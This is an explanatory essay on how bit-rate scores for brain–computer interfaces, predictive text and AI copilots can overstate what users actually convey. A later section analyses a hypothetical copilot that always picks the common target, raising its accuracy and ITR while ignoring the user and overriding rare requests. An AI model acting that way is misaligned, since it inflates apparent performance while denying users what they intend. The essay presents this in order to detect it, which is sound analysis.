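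These scores can be checked against typing, a task people want to do. On a 6 × 6 grid, the three scores amount to about 43, 26 and 16 correct selections per minute, after subtracting the wrong ones. When the same people copied sentences on an on-screen keyboard without word prediction, they typed 39, 32 and 14 correct characters per minute, using the better of two layouts each tried. The sample is only three people, but the grid results ranked them in the same order as their typing speeds and were close to those speeds.

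The computer chose the targets in the grid and the sentences in the copying test, so neither shows directly that people could express their own thoughts. T6 also answered questions in her own words, typing 24.4 correct characters per minute while deciding what to say, compared with 31.6 when copying on the same keyboard. She could still move her fingers, so her score might have depended on those movements, but she again averaged 2.2 bits per second when she suppressed them as well as she could.

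In Singer-Clark and colleagues' study, surgeons had placed the participant's electrodes in an area associated with speech so that he could use a speech decoder. He still averaged 2.90 bits per second with a cursor on a 14 × 14 grid. The computer helped to steer the cursor during calibration but not during the test. He also used the cursor at home to browse Netflix and play a word game.

That score describes someone doing nothing else. In a separate task on a simpler layout, the researchers sometimes asked him to say a word while he moved the cursor. His median time to reach a target rose from about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds, apparently because the brain activity for speaking disturbed the cursor. Someone who wants to talk while working would notice this slowdown, which a standard grid test would not measure.

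### Bigger grids, higher scores

The same man had averaged only 1.67 bits per second on a 6 × 6 grid. Singer-Clark and colleagues changed the cursor's speed settings when they switched to the larger grid, so the improvement has more than one cause. Part of it comes from the scoring, which counts each correct selection as 5.13 bits on a 6 × 6 grid and 7.61 bits on a 14 × 14 grid. If he had selected squares at the same pace and accuracy as before, his score would still have risen to about 2.5 bits per second.

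Smaller squares are harder to hit, which offsets part of the gain in bits per selection. Pandarinath and colleagues also tested T5 on a 9 × 9 grid, where his score rose from 3.7 to 4.16 bits per second. The scores imply that his net rate of correct selections fell by about 9%, from 0.72 to 0.66 per second, but each selection was worth 23% more bits.

Fitts' law helps explain why a finer grid can raise a user's score. Halving the width of every square on a screen of fixed size quadruples the number of squares. Each selection then carries 2 more bits, while the index of difficulty rises by at most 1 bit. The score therefore tends to increase until the squares are so small that the user misses too often or has to slow down too much. A precise device can benefit from a finer grid than a shaky one can, so it's reasonable to let each device use the grid that suits it, as long as researchers report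 the square size.

This matters for the best-known scores, which come from the American company Neuralink. It uses a grid task called Webgrid, which anyone can try online with a mouse. In its *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024), Neuralink reported that its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed by a spinal cord injury, reached 4.6 bits per second in his first research session and later 8.0. Neuralink's engineers scored about 10 with a mouse. The company also said that its second participant, Alex, beat the previous record for non-Neuralink devices on his first day. In January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), Neuralink said that several participants had passed the 8 to 10 bits per second typical of mouse users, and that one, Nick, had exceeded 10 within his first week.

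| Participants | Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| T5, T6 and T7 (Pandarinath and colleagues) | 6 × 6 grid | 3.7, 2.2 and 1.4, averages |
| T5 (Pandarinath and colleagues) | 9 × 9 grid | 4.16, average |
| One man with ALS (Singer-Clark and colleagues) | 14 × 14 grid | 2.90, average |
| Noland Arbaugh (Neuralink) | Webgrid, size not given | 8.0, best |
| Nick (Tesla North) | Cursor control, grid size not given | over 10, within first week |

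Neuralink's progress is impressive, but the scores in the table can't be ranked directly. Neuralink plotted Arbaugh's best performance each day, whereas the academic groups averaged over whole sets of tests. The grid size is also missing, and it affects how many selections a score represents. The public Webgrid has 30 × 30 squares, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. If Arbaugh used that size and the company applied the achieved-bit-rate formula, 8.0 bits per second would mean about 49 correct selections per minute after subtracting errors. On a 6 × 6 grid, the same score would require about 94.

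Scores in bits per second are not always comparable across tests. In tests that follow the ISO standard for pointing devices, a mouse usually scores between 3.7 and 4.9 bits per second, about half of what Neuralink's engineers scored on Webgrid. Practice may explain some of the difference, but the tests also count different things. The ISO test counts the positions a movement could have reached along a line, while Webgrid counts every square on a surface. An implant that scores 8 on Webgrid is therefore not necessarily better than a mouse that scores 4.5 on the ISO test.

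Arbaugh's scores also depended on the implant's hardware and software. In the weeks after his surgery, some of the implant's electrode threads pulled back out of his brain and his score fell. Neuralink then made its recording algorithm more sensitive, improved the translation of signals into cursor movement and changed the user interface. After these changes, his score rose above its earlier level. He gained control in the ordinary sense that he could select what he wanted more quickly. But the score reflects both the person and the software, and their contributions become harder to separate once an AI copilot starts guessing the target.

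### Reading a brain that gives no commands

In 2025 another American company, Paradromics, reported more than 200 bits per second for its Connexus implant, about twenty times the scores from Neuralink's participants. The preprint *SONIC* (2025), by Perkins and colleagues, describes the test. The company's researchers played rapid sequences of pure tones to sheep, recorded activity in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound, and trained a neural network to identify the tones from the recordings. Their score is the mutual information between the tones played and the tones the network identified.

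A conference poster by Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, reports average rates of 201.9 and 230.1 bits per second for two sheep. The network used signals from 421 electrodes, recorded between 10 and 60 milliseconds after each tone began, and the researchers tested it on held-out data. In exploratory tests, tones lasting about 10 milliseconds gave the highest rates. At a hundred tones per second, 200 bits per second is about 2 bits per tone.

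The sheep gave no voluntary commands and only heard tones that the experimenters chose. The experimenters also supplied the text in the company's demonstration of fast text. Paradromics' *Think Fast* explains that the researchers gave each letter its own sequence of five tones, played the sequences to a sheep, and turned the tones decoded from its brain activity back into letters.

This is a sensible way to test hardware because companies can compare implants before they operate on anyone, just as chip makers run standard tests before their customers write software. The researchers also measured delay, which matters a great deal for a cursor or a synthetic voice. The implant still delivered more than 100 bits per second with a total delay of 11 milliseconds. Leaving electrodes out of the analysis lowered the rate, which suggests adding more would raise it. Paradromics accepts that performance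 on this test "cannot be expected to generalize directly to other applications."

The company's comparisons are harder to defend. It compared the 200 bits per second with the scores of Neuralink's participants and with transcribed human speech, which it puts at about 40 bits per second. Those people were choosing a square to click or a word to say. A person who wants to speak has to form an intention first, and the implant has to find traces of that intention outside the auditory cortex, where it recorded the sheep's brain activity. The sheep experiment shows that the implant can read a lot of detail from the auditory cortex, but only a test with people can establish how quickly a person could send commands through it.

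An earlier study, *World's fastest brain-computer interface* (Nagel and Spüler, 2019), gives some idea of how large the gap can be, because it calculated both kinds of rate from EEG recordings of the same nine people. For the passive rate, a patch on a screen turned black or white at random 60 times a second, and a neural network guessed each colour from the quarter of a second of EEG that followed. It was right 74.9% of the time. That is worth about a fifth of a bit per guess, but with 3,600 guesses a minute the average came to 701 bits per minute, or 11.7 per second. The participants only had to keep looking at the patch. Nagel and Spüler describe this as one computer sending a message to another, with the person's eyes and brain as the noisy channel between them.

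The control rate was measured with a keyboard of 32 keys, each flickering in its own pattern. The participant looked at a key, and the computer selected the key whose pattern best matched the one the network decoded from the EEG. The selections were 95.9% accurate, but the average rate was only 183 bits per minute, or 3.1 per second. A choice among 32 keys conveys at most 5 bits, and each selection took 1.5 seconds including a pause, so the rate could not exceed 200 bits per minute however well the network decoded the EEG. The participant with the clearest signals beat the one with the weakest by 898 bits per minute in the passive setting, but by only 47 in the control setting.

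More keys would raise the limit. A simulation with 500,000 flicker patterns reached 370 bits per minute, still about half the passive figure. Nagel and Spüler call this "just a theoretical exercise", since no one could use a keyboard with half a million keys. Shorter selections would also help, but they judged that selections under about a second would make the system too fast to use in practice. The limit on control in this case was how quickly people can find and choose what they want, not how much the electrodes can read.

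A person in control must also be able to do nothing, but most laboratory tests assume that the user always wants to select something. Neither the ITR nor the achieved bit rate measures whether an interface correctly makes no selection when the user wants none. Nagel and Spüler point out that, without idle detection, an interface will click links at random while its user is reading, or move a wheelchair whose user has stopped to enjoy a sunset. They therefore also tested a self-paced speller, which waits until it has enough evidence that the user is looking at a key. In simulations with recordings from ten people, it produced 35 correct letters per minute, or 2.9 bits per second. Because better decoding could add little to that speed, they expected language models and predictive spelling to become more important.

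## Whose bits are they when a language model predicts the text?

Almost every English writer wants an "e" after "becaus", but typing it on a keyboard takes a full keypress, the same as typing an unexpected letter. David MacKay, a physicist at Cambridge, thought this was wasteful. He argued in *Dasher* (MacKay, 2004) that a choice among 64 keys could convey 6 bits, while English text contains only about 1 bit per character. He and David Ward built a writing system, also called Dasher, in which predictable letters take less effort to write than surprising ones.

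### Writing by steering

Dasher is based on arithmetic coding, a way of compressing text into a short string of binary digits. Arithmetic coding arranges every possible text alphabetically along a line from 0 to 1. A language model, which estimates how likely each letter is to come next, divides the line among the possible first letters and gives each a stretch as long as its probability. It then divides each stretch among the possible second letters in proportion to their probabilities, and so on. Every text gets its own stretch, whose length is the product of the probabilities of its letters.

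Suppose the model gives t a probability of 1/8 as the first letter, h a probability of 1/2 after t, and e a probability of 1/2 after th. The stretch for "the" is then 1/32 of the line. The compressor sends the word as a binary number that falls inside that stretch. Each binary digit halves the part of the line that is still possible, so narrowing the line to 1/32 takes five digits. In general, the number of bits needed to send a text is its surprisal in bits, plus at most two more for the whole message because the halvings may not line up with the edges of the stretch. The receiver has the same model, so they can divide the line in the same way and find the text whose stretch contains the number.

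In Dasher, the computer acts as the receiver, and the user's steering replaces the binary number. The line runs down the screen as a column of nested boxes, one for each letter, and the view zooms in wherever the user points. Dasher adds a letter to the text when its box crosses the middle of the screen, and erases it if the user zooms back out. Ward and MacKay (2002), in *Fast Hands-free Writing by Gaze Direction*, compare this to finding a book in a library that holds every possible book, where likelier books get more shelf space.

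Each doubling of the magnification corresponds to one bit. If the magnification doubles twice a second, writing "the" takes about 2.5 seconds. The texting abbreviation "thx" is also on the shelf, but if x has a probability of 1/4,096 after "th", the user must magnify the view 65,536 times, which takes 16 bits and 8 seconds. If the 26 letters and the space always had equal boxes, "thx" would take 14.3 bits. Because the shelf has a fixed length, giving more space to likely texts leaves less for unlikely ones.

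Ward and MacKay tested Dasher with an eye tracker, using dictation from Jane Austen's *Emma*. After an hour's practice, the fastest user wrote 25 words per minute, compared with 15 on an on-screen keyboard with word completion, and the keyboard produced about five times as many errors. The conditions were favourable, though. The language model had trained on other passages from *Emma*, and *An Evaluation of Dasher with a High-Performance Language Model* (Rough, Vertanen and Kristensson, 2014) points out that the two expert users were Ward and MacKay themselves. The two novices reached only about 12 and 14 words per minute.

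Rough and colleagues ran larger tests with a model trained on Twitter posts. In the second, 12 people wrote sentences from real emails. By the last session they averaged 14.2 words per minute with Dasher and 7.0 when typing by staring at keys, with no significant difference in errors. Better models might let people write ordinary text with even less input, but *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) notes that Dasher needs predictions very quickly, because it displays many possible continuations at once.

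### 95 bits or 20?

Suppose someone writes 20 characters in 10 seconds. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits. The text would then contain 95 bits, and the rate would be 9.5 bits per second. At one bit per character, the same text contains 20 bits and the rate is 2 bits per second.

A receiver who knew no English would need all 95 bits to tell the text apart from every other string of 20 characters. A receiver with a good model of English needs only 20 bits from the user, and these are the user's contribution. The model's predictions save the user from sending the other 75.

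Now suppose this person can steer at 2 bits per second. The text would take them 48 seconds with equal boxes for all 27 symbols, and 10 seconds with the language model. If we count every symbol as equally likely, their score rises from 2 to 9.5 bits per second, as though they had become nearly five times better at steering. If we count one bit per character, it rises from about 0.4 to 2. The increase is real in both cases, because they do communicate nearly five times as fast. But only the second calculation gives a score with the model that matches their steering rate. Their score without the model is lower because they used most of their steering to select letters that the receiver could have guessed.

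The user's share also depends on which model predicts the text. MacKay puts English at about 1 bit per character, while *User-Adaptive Text Entry for Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2019) estimates at most 1.75. Rough and colleagues' model needed about 2.1 bits per character on emails like those in their tests. With that model, 14.2 words per minute comes to about 2.4 bits per second, similar to the scores of some people who steer a cursor with a brain implant. The same typing speed would come to 5.9 bits per second if all 32 symbols in the model's alphabet were equally likely, and to less than 2.4 with a better model.

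### A single score for typing

People can type faster by making more mistakes, which makes it hard for researchers to compare keyboards. *Text Entry Throughput* (Zhang, Zhai and Wobbrock, 2019) combines speed and accuracy into one score by treating the person and the keyboard together as a noisy channel. The input is a phrase the person has to copy, and the output is what they type.

To calculate throughput, the software lines up the two strings and counts wrong, missing and extra letters. Shannon's example of a noisy line has wrong symbols but no missing or extra ones, so Zhang and colleagues add an imaginary null character. They treat a missing letter as a letter that turned into a null, and an extra letter as a null that turned into a letter. Few people make enough mistakes in a laboratory for researchers to estimate how often they type, say, z instead of a, so the method spreads the overall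 rate of each kind of error evenly over the alphabet. Throughput is the mutual information between the two strings, in bits per character, multiplied by the typing speed.

In their worked example, someone copies two short phrases with 46 letters right, 2 wrong and 7 missing. An English letter carries 4.09 bits on average if the receiver knows only how common each letter is. The errors reduce this by 0.85 bits, to 3.24 bits per character. At four characters per second, the throughput is about 13 bits per second.

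Zhang and colleagues then had 16 people type on a laptop in five styles, from extremely careful to extremely fast. The standard deviation across styles was 13% of the average for typing speed but only 3% for throughput. Throughput also varied the least of the measures they compared on a smartphone, so it seems to capture how well someone types whether or not they are in a hurry.

It is less suitable for separating the typist's contribution from the software's. Zhang and colleagues assign every English text 4.09 bits per character, because a small set of phrases gives poor estimates of letter frequencies and because a tester shouldn't be able to raise the score by choosing convenient phrases. The final "e" in "because" therefore counts as much as the first "b". The 20 characters from the earlier example contain 82 bits by this measure, much closer to the 95 for a receiver who knows no English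 than to the 20 for one who knows it well.

The calculation also uses only the phrase, the copy and the time taken, so it works for any input method. Suppose a user types "be" and the phone offers three equally likely words, one of them "because". Tapping it adds five letters, which count as about 20 bits, but the tap conveys only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits about which word the user wanted, and the software predicted the rest. The score is fine for someone choosing a phone keyboard, who wants to know how quickly the text appears, but it would overstate what the user contributed.

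### Slower typing with a higher score

The information transfer rate (ITR) has this problem too, because it treats all options as equally likely. Mistakes can also raise it. *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models* (Speier, Arnold and Pouratian, 2013) points out that when two people type the same text, the slower one can get the higher ITR.

For example, suppose two people each type a ten-letter message on a 36-symbol speller. Ann makes no mistakes and finishes in 10 minutes. Her 10 selections are worth 5.17 bits each, so her ITR is 5.2 bits per minute. Ben makes five mistakes and corrects each one by selecting the delete key and then the right letter, so he makes 20 selections, 15 of them correct. At 75% accuracy, the formula gives 3.08 bits per selection, or 61.5 bits in total. If he takes 11 minutes, his ITR is 5.6 bits per minute, which is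 higher than Ann's even though he took longer to write the same message.

Ben scores higher because the formula counts his deletions and second attempts as new information. The achieved bit rate, which subtracts wrong selections from correct ones, correctly ranks Ann higher, at 5.1 bits per minute to Ben's 4.7. But it treats every letter as equally likely.

Speier and colleagues instead calculate mutual information from the accuracy of the finished text. The simplest version of their measure uses the frequency of each letter in English. A second version also uses the preceding letters, and a third adds the information in near misses. They applied these and several older measures to 11 published studies of brain–computer interfaces. In six of the studies, a different measure could have changed the conclusion. These are some of the results:

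| System | ITR (bits per minute) | Using letter frequencies | Using the two preceding letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speller with prediction | 17.9 | 21.6 | 12.7 |
| Same study, without prediction | 19.3 | 12.8 | 7.5 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Same study, 6 × 6 grid | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Speller using language statistics | 33.2 | 26.4 | 15.7 |

The first two rows come from the same experiment. People produced 5.3 finished characters per minute with prediction and 3.1 without it, but the ITR was lower with prediction because they made selections at a similar pace and slightly less accurately, and the ITR doesn't include the extra text those selections produced. The ITR was also as high for the 3 × 3 grid as for the 6 × 6 one, though nine symbols aren't enough to write most English words.

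In the last row, accounting for the two preceding letters cuts the score by more than half. The lower score is closer to what the user contributed, but probably still too high for software that predicts whole words. If the software completes "because", each later letter is fairly predictable from the two before it, but a model that had read the whole sentence could predict it better.

The choice of measure also affects how researchers design these systems. One of the spellers selected a letter only when its confidence in that letter reached a threshold. Tuning for the highest ITR put the threshold at 86%, while tuning for the version that includes near misses put it at 49%. The lower threshold conveys more information in theory, but Speier and colleagues warn that it may produce too many errors for a reader who doesn't know which mistakes the speller tends to make.

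### Spellers with large language models

*Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* (Parthasarathy, Soetedjo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much prediction could speed up the flashing-grid speller. It used EEG recordings from 78 healthy adults to simulate each person spelling the 7,892-character Declaration of Independence. The simulated speller combined the EEG evidence with a language model's predictions and kept flashing letters until one option reached a probability of 95%. Up to six suggested words replaced the digits on the grid.

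The researchers compared 14 language models with a perfect predictor, which always gave the correct next letter or word a probability of 1. The perfect predictor set an upper limit on how much any language model could help in their design.

| Speller | Trained on the user's own EEG (bits per minute) | Trained on other people's EEG (bits per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Random flashing, no word suggestions | 51.9 | 34.0 |
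| Perfect prediction of letters | 55.9 | 38.0 |
| Best language model | 75.4 | 60.2 |
| Perfect prediction of words | 78.2 | 62.8 |

The best models improved the ITR by about 45% with the user's own training data and by about 75% without it, which could spare new users a long calibration. They came within 5% of the perfect word predictor. GPT-2, released in 2019, did as well as much larger models, so a more advanced one would add little here. Parthasarathy and colleagues estimate that the brain response itself would allow at least 103 bits per minute, so they expect further gains to come mainly from better EEG recording and decoding. These results come from simulations that leave out tiredness, wandering attention and the time the language model takes to run. People with ALS may also have weaker brain responses than the healthy volunteers.

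The ITR in this study includes the language model's contribution. Every correct selection on the 36-symbol grid counts as 5.17 bits, however predictable it was. Suppose the model gives "u" a probability of 96% after "q". The surprisal of that letter is 0.06 bits, and by the 95% rule the speller could select it before the EEG had provided any evidence, but it would still count as 5.17 bits. Prediction therefore raises the ITR by making selections faster.

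In the extreme case, a perfect predictor gives the correct word a probability of 1. No brain signal can change that, so the user contributes zero bits, yet the score is at its highest, 78.2 bits per minute. This doesn't undermine the study's main finding, because the study uses the perfect predictor to show how much room for improvement remains. But it does mean that we can't read the increase from 52 to 75 bits per minute as an increase in what users convey with their brains.

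### Cheaper words and dearer ones

Prediction is very valuable to someone who can only send one or two bits per second. *DASHER* (Wills and MacKay, 2006) proposed Dasher for brain–computer interfaces because their signals are slow and noisy. A user who spends less effort on the ends of common words has more left for a name or a joke. Rough and colleagues' participants found Dasher less frustrating than typing with their eyes, although some had trouble going back to correct a mistake.

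Some of the information behind a prediction can come from the user. In Vertanen and MacKay's *Speech Dasher* (2014), people say what they want to write, then steer through the speech recogniser's guesses to confirm or correct them. After several hours of practice, they wrote 40 corrected words per minute using only speech and gaze. Their speech had already supplied much of the information they would otherwise have had to enter by steering, so a language model does not account for the whole reduction in steering.

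The drawback of prediction is that a likely message takes less input than an unlikely one, whichever the user has in mind. Suppose someone has written "I feel" and the model gives "better" a probability of 1/8 and "bitter" 1/1,024. The user must supply 3 bits to write "better" and 10 bits to write "bitter". At 2 bits per second, that takes 1.5 seconds for "better" and 5 seconds for "bitter". A patient user can still write "bitter" with Dasher.

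When software guesses from an ambiguous signal, the user may not get the word they want at all. With the same two probabilities, a brain signal would have to favour "bitter" by more than 128 to 1 before the decoder picked it over "better". *3-Key-Input* (Kimura, 2026) simulated an extreme case, a keyboard with only three keys. Each key stands for about a third of the alphabet, and GPT-4o works out the words from the sequence of key presses and the context. The keys supply 1.54 bits per character, more than the roughly 1.1 bits that Kimura takes English to contain, but 9.5% of the characters were still wrong.

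English may average 1.1 bits per character, but a technical term needs far more and an "e" after "becaus" needs almost none. With three keys, the user sends the same number of bits per character for both. The errors therefore fell mostly on nouns and verbs, with common words replacing specialised ones, such as "values" for "volume". Function words like "the" were usually correct. Technical sentences had about twice the error rate of business ones, which contain more stock phrases. Kimura's test didn't involve human writers, who could have looked at a preview and corrected the mistakes. But it suggests that an average number of bits per character is a poor guide to whether the important words come out right. Dasher handles this better, since users can send more bits for a word when it matters to them.

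A writer might also see the suggestion "better" and accept it as good enough. The Dasher trials, the typing experiments and the speller simulations don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose the text in advance. Suggestions could change how fast people wrote it, but not what they were supposed to write. To measure the effect on wording, an experimenter would have to let people compose their own text with and without suggestions and compare the results.

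Such a change can't be detected from any of the bit rates alone. "Better" and "bitter" both have six letters, or 28.5 bits if all symbols are equally likely. A user who insists on "bitter" scores 5.7 bits per second for that word, while one who gives in and accepts "better" scores 19. If we count surprisal instead, both score 2 bits per second, so we still can't tell from the score which user wrote what they meant.

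## When an AI copilot raises the score, does the user have more control?

A copilot is software that helps a person steer a cursor or robot arm by predicting where the person is trying to move it, much as a language model predicts the next letter. It uses the person's movements so far and sometimes a camera's view of the surroundings. Engineers call this arrangement shared autonomy because the user's commands and the machine's policy together determine what happens.

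### How a copilot shares the controls

Suppose someone wearing an electrode cap wants a robot arm to fetch a cup that stands to the left of a glass. A decoder translates the EEG into a velocity, such as 5 centimetres per second to the left, and keeps updating it. The signal is noisy, so the arm drifts and overshoots. The copilot starts with a list of possible goals and an estimate of how often people want each one. It then revises these estimates with Bayes' rule, according to how well each goal would explain the commands:

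P(goal | commands) ∝ P(goal) × P(commands | goal)

Once one goal is much likelier than the others, the copilot works out its own velocity towards it. A simple way to combine the two velocities is a weighted average:

movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × copilot's command

When α is 0 the user steers alone, and when α is 1 the copilot does. Suppose α is 0.8 and the user wants the cup, but the copilot has wrongly predicted that the target is the glass. If the user commands 5 centimetres per second to the left and the copilot commands 5 to the right, the arm moves right at 3. The user can still get the cup, but only by sending commands that change the copilot's prediction.

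Some systems carry out a whole pre-planned action instead of blending commands. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes systems that do this once they detect a particular brain state, such as an imagined movement. They can outperform direct control, but users preferred to have more say. Other designs only intervene to prevent accidents. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found that 18 papers, 27% of those it covered, explicitly discussed shared control, mainly for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation. A copilot has to identify the user's goal to fetch a cup, but not to stop a wheelchair before it hits a wall.

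### Moving blocks with an electrode cap

*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Johannes Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two copilots built at the University of California, Los Angeles, one for a cursor and one for a robot arm. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), three of the four participants had no motor impairment and the fourth was a man paralysed from the waist down. The researchers chose people whose EEG changed clearly when they made or attempted certain movements. They turned away two other people with spinal cord injuries after one day because attempted leg movements produced too weak a signal. The results therefore come from people for whom the decoder already worked fairly well.

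The published dataset, *Data (2025)*, describes the decoder as a convolutional neural network combined with a Kalman filter. The network recognised attempted actions from the EEG, and the filter turned noisy estimates into steadier movement. Eye movements also show up in EEG, so a decoder can learn to follow the user's gaze by accident. To prevent this, the researchers trained the decoder with prompts such as "Left Leg" that appeared at any of eight positions on the screen, regardless of the action they named. They then tried to infer a prompt's position from the network's internal activity and did not consistently do better than chance.

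In the cursor task, the participant had 24 seconds to reach one of eight targets in a ring and stay on it for half a second. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the copilot, a small neural network with a memory of earlier moments. It had to infer the goal, but the regular layout made this easier. After each outer target the next one was always in the centre, so the researchers left the return trips out of their statistics. With the copilot, the paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate. The preprint, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, had reported a best improvement of 4.3 times.

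For the arm, a camera and an object-recognition model located four blocks and four crosses on a table. The copilot knew where all of them were, but it had to rely on the user's steering to choose among them. If the gripper came within 2.54 centimetres of an available block, the arm picked the block up, and if it then came that close to an available cross, the arm put the block down. Neighbouring blocks were at least 12 centimetres apart. The user therefore had to select a block, but didn't have to position the gripper precisely. The researchers compared this with a condition in which users had to position the gripper for each grasp without help. These are the numbers of successful trials in which participants moved a single block to a cross:

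| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| H1, unimpaired | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| H2, unimpaired | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| H4, unimpaired | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

In a longer task, participants had to move all four blocks to particular crosses in a particular order. With the copilot, the paralysed man took about six and a half minutes. There are 24 orders in which to pick up four blocks and 24 ways to assign them to four crosses, so the instructions contain at most log₂ 576, or 9.2 bits. The copilot let him complete a task he could not do alone, even though he conveyed at most about 0.02 bits per second, roughly a hundredth of the rate people with brain implants have achieved by clicking on a grid.

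The copilot sometimes hindered him. In four of his seven trials at the longer task, it also used his direction of travel to infer which object he wanted. It once passed over the correct block and picked up a wrong one, and twice it failed to put a block down on a cross he had reached. Lee and colleagues dropped the direction rule in his later trials.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández calls the study a preliminary proof of concept, with only one patient and tasks that don't simulate daily life. He also writes that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user." A higher success rate alone doesn't show that the user kept control, because a copilot can also succeed by guessing what people usually want.

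### A copilot that ignores its user

A copilot can score well in the same way as the eight-button device that always selects button 1. Suppose a user chooses between two targets and wants one of them 90% of the time. If the copilot always selects that target, the ITR formula gives

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits per selection

The mutual information between what the user wants and what they get is again zero, and even a perfect interface could convey only 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90/10 choice. The formula therefore gives a copilot that conveys no information a score above that maximum.

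An engineer could build this copilot unintentionally by maximising accuracy. Suppose the decoder reads the user's intention correctly 85% of the time, whichever target they want. A reading of "rare" then favours the rare target by 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. But the user chooses the common target nine times as often as the rare one. Combining these odds with Bayes' rule leaves the common target ahead by about 1.6 to 1. A reading of "common" puts it further ahead, so the most accurate choice is always the common target, whatever the decoder reads.

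Adding this copilot raises accuracy from 85% to 90% and the ITR from 0.39 to 0.53 bits, but the mutual information falls from 0.15 bits to zero. When the user wants the rare target, their chance of getting it drops from 85% to zero.

### Checking outcomes against intentions

To detect this, researchers need to record what the user wanted on each trial as well as how often the system was right. For 1,000 selections, the results would look like this on average:

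| User wants | Decoder alone selects common | Decoder alone selects rare | Copilot selects common | Copilot selects rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common target (900) | 765 | 135 | 900 | 0 |
| Rare target (100) | 15 | 85 | 100 | 0 |

The mutual information between goal g and outcome o comes directly from these counts:

I(G; O) = Σ p(g, o) log₂ [p(g, o) / (p(g) p(o))]

The ratio in brackets compares how often a goal and an outcome occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. With the decoder alone, users who want the rare target get it 85 times. If goals and outcomes were unrelated, this would happen 22 times, because the rare target makes up 10% of goals and 22% of outcomes. Adding the terms for all four cells gives 0.15 bits. With the copilot, every cell that isn't empty holds the number that unrelated goals and outcomes would produce. The ratios for those cells are all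 1, so their logarithms are zero and the sum is zero bits.

Researchers can then compare this result with that of the decoder alone on the same task, to see whether the copilot increases the mutual information or only the accuracy. They could also give the copilot commands recorded when the user had a different goal. Any success that remains must come from information the copilot already has about the task. They should also compare accuracy with that of always choosing the most popular target, which is 90% in this example.

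In a small sample, chance alone can make goals and outcomes look related. With eight goals, eight outcomes and 80 trials, the raw estimate would average roughly 0.4 bits even if the copilot ignored the user. Researchers can measure this bias by shuffling the goals among the trials many times and recalculating the estimate each time.

A simpler precaution is to assign all targets equally often. A copilot that always picked the same one of eight targets would then succeed only 12.5% of the time, and its ITR would correctly be zero. But people at home want some things more often than others, and a copilot that has learned their habits might behave very differently there. A balanced test can't measure how often it would override an unusual request.

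Even with balanced targets, success doesn't always require information from the user. In Lee and colleagues' cursor task, a trial failed only if time ran out. Within the 24 seconds allowed, a cursor moving at about 2.6 centimetres per second could visit every target on the ring and rest on each for half a second, so it would eventually hit the right one without any information from the user. This would be slow, and it doesn't mean that their copilot worked this way. But to measure the information in this task, researchers would need to record the first target on which the cursor came to rest, whether or not it was the right one.

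The arm results are easier to interpret. Four blocks and four crosses make 16 possible pairs, so random choices would match the assigned pair in about two of 32 trials. The paralysed man succeeded in ten, so his commands probably influenced which block went where. The number of bits depends not only on this success count but also on what happened in the other 22 trials. If the arm moved nothing in any of them, each trial conveyed an average of 1.25 bits about which pair the researchers had assigned. If it completed wrong pairs instead, spread evenly over the 15 possibilities, each trial conveyed only about 0.4 bits.

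A copilot can increase this information by preventing some of it from being lost between the user and the outcome, even though processing a signal can't add information about its source. Without the copilot, the man might have steered the arm to the correct block and then failed to grasp it, so his choice would have had no effect. By taking over the grasp, the copilot gave him more control over where the blocks ended up, even if he had less control over the gripper.

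### Why help sometimes feels like control

Users have an impression of how much control they have, but rarely a table of their intentions and outcomes. Psychologists call the experience of causing an action or its result the sense of agency. They often measure it by asking people for ratings, or less directly through an illusion called intentional binding. When people press a button on purpose and hear a beep shortly afterwards, they tend to judge the delay to be shorter than it was. If a machine moves their finger, they tend to judge it to be longer. *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) brought this method to human–computer interaction.

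*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes an experiment in which people clicked on a target with a mouse while the computer gave them varying amounts of help with aiming. A tone followed each click after a random delay, and people estimated how long the delay had been. The paper reports that binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its result as closer together in time, survived mild assistance but weakened significantly with medium and high assistance, even when the computer carried out the user's intention correctly. It reports a similar pattern in a flight simulator, where Berberian and colleagues automated more and more of the steps needed to avoid another plane. The more steps the computer took over, the longer people judged the delay between action and result to be.

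Other experiments found the reverse. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students steer a moving dot into a square by pressing the left and right keys. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the 60 trials, the computer carried out every command. In the other half, whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the target, the computer discarded commands that would have turned it away. The researchers didn't tell the students about this help.

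At delays of 400 and 700 milliseconds, the students finished faster with help and rated their control over the dot higher, even though the computer had discarded some of their commands. At 100 milliseconds, help made no significant difference to speed or ratings. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) reports that a later study found the same increase in felt control when people knew about the assistance, so not knowing about it can't be the whole explanation.

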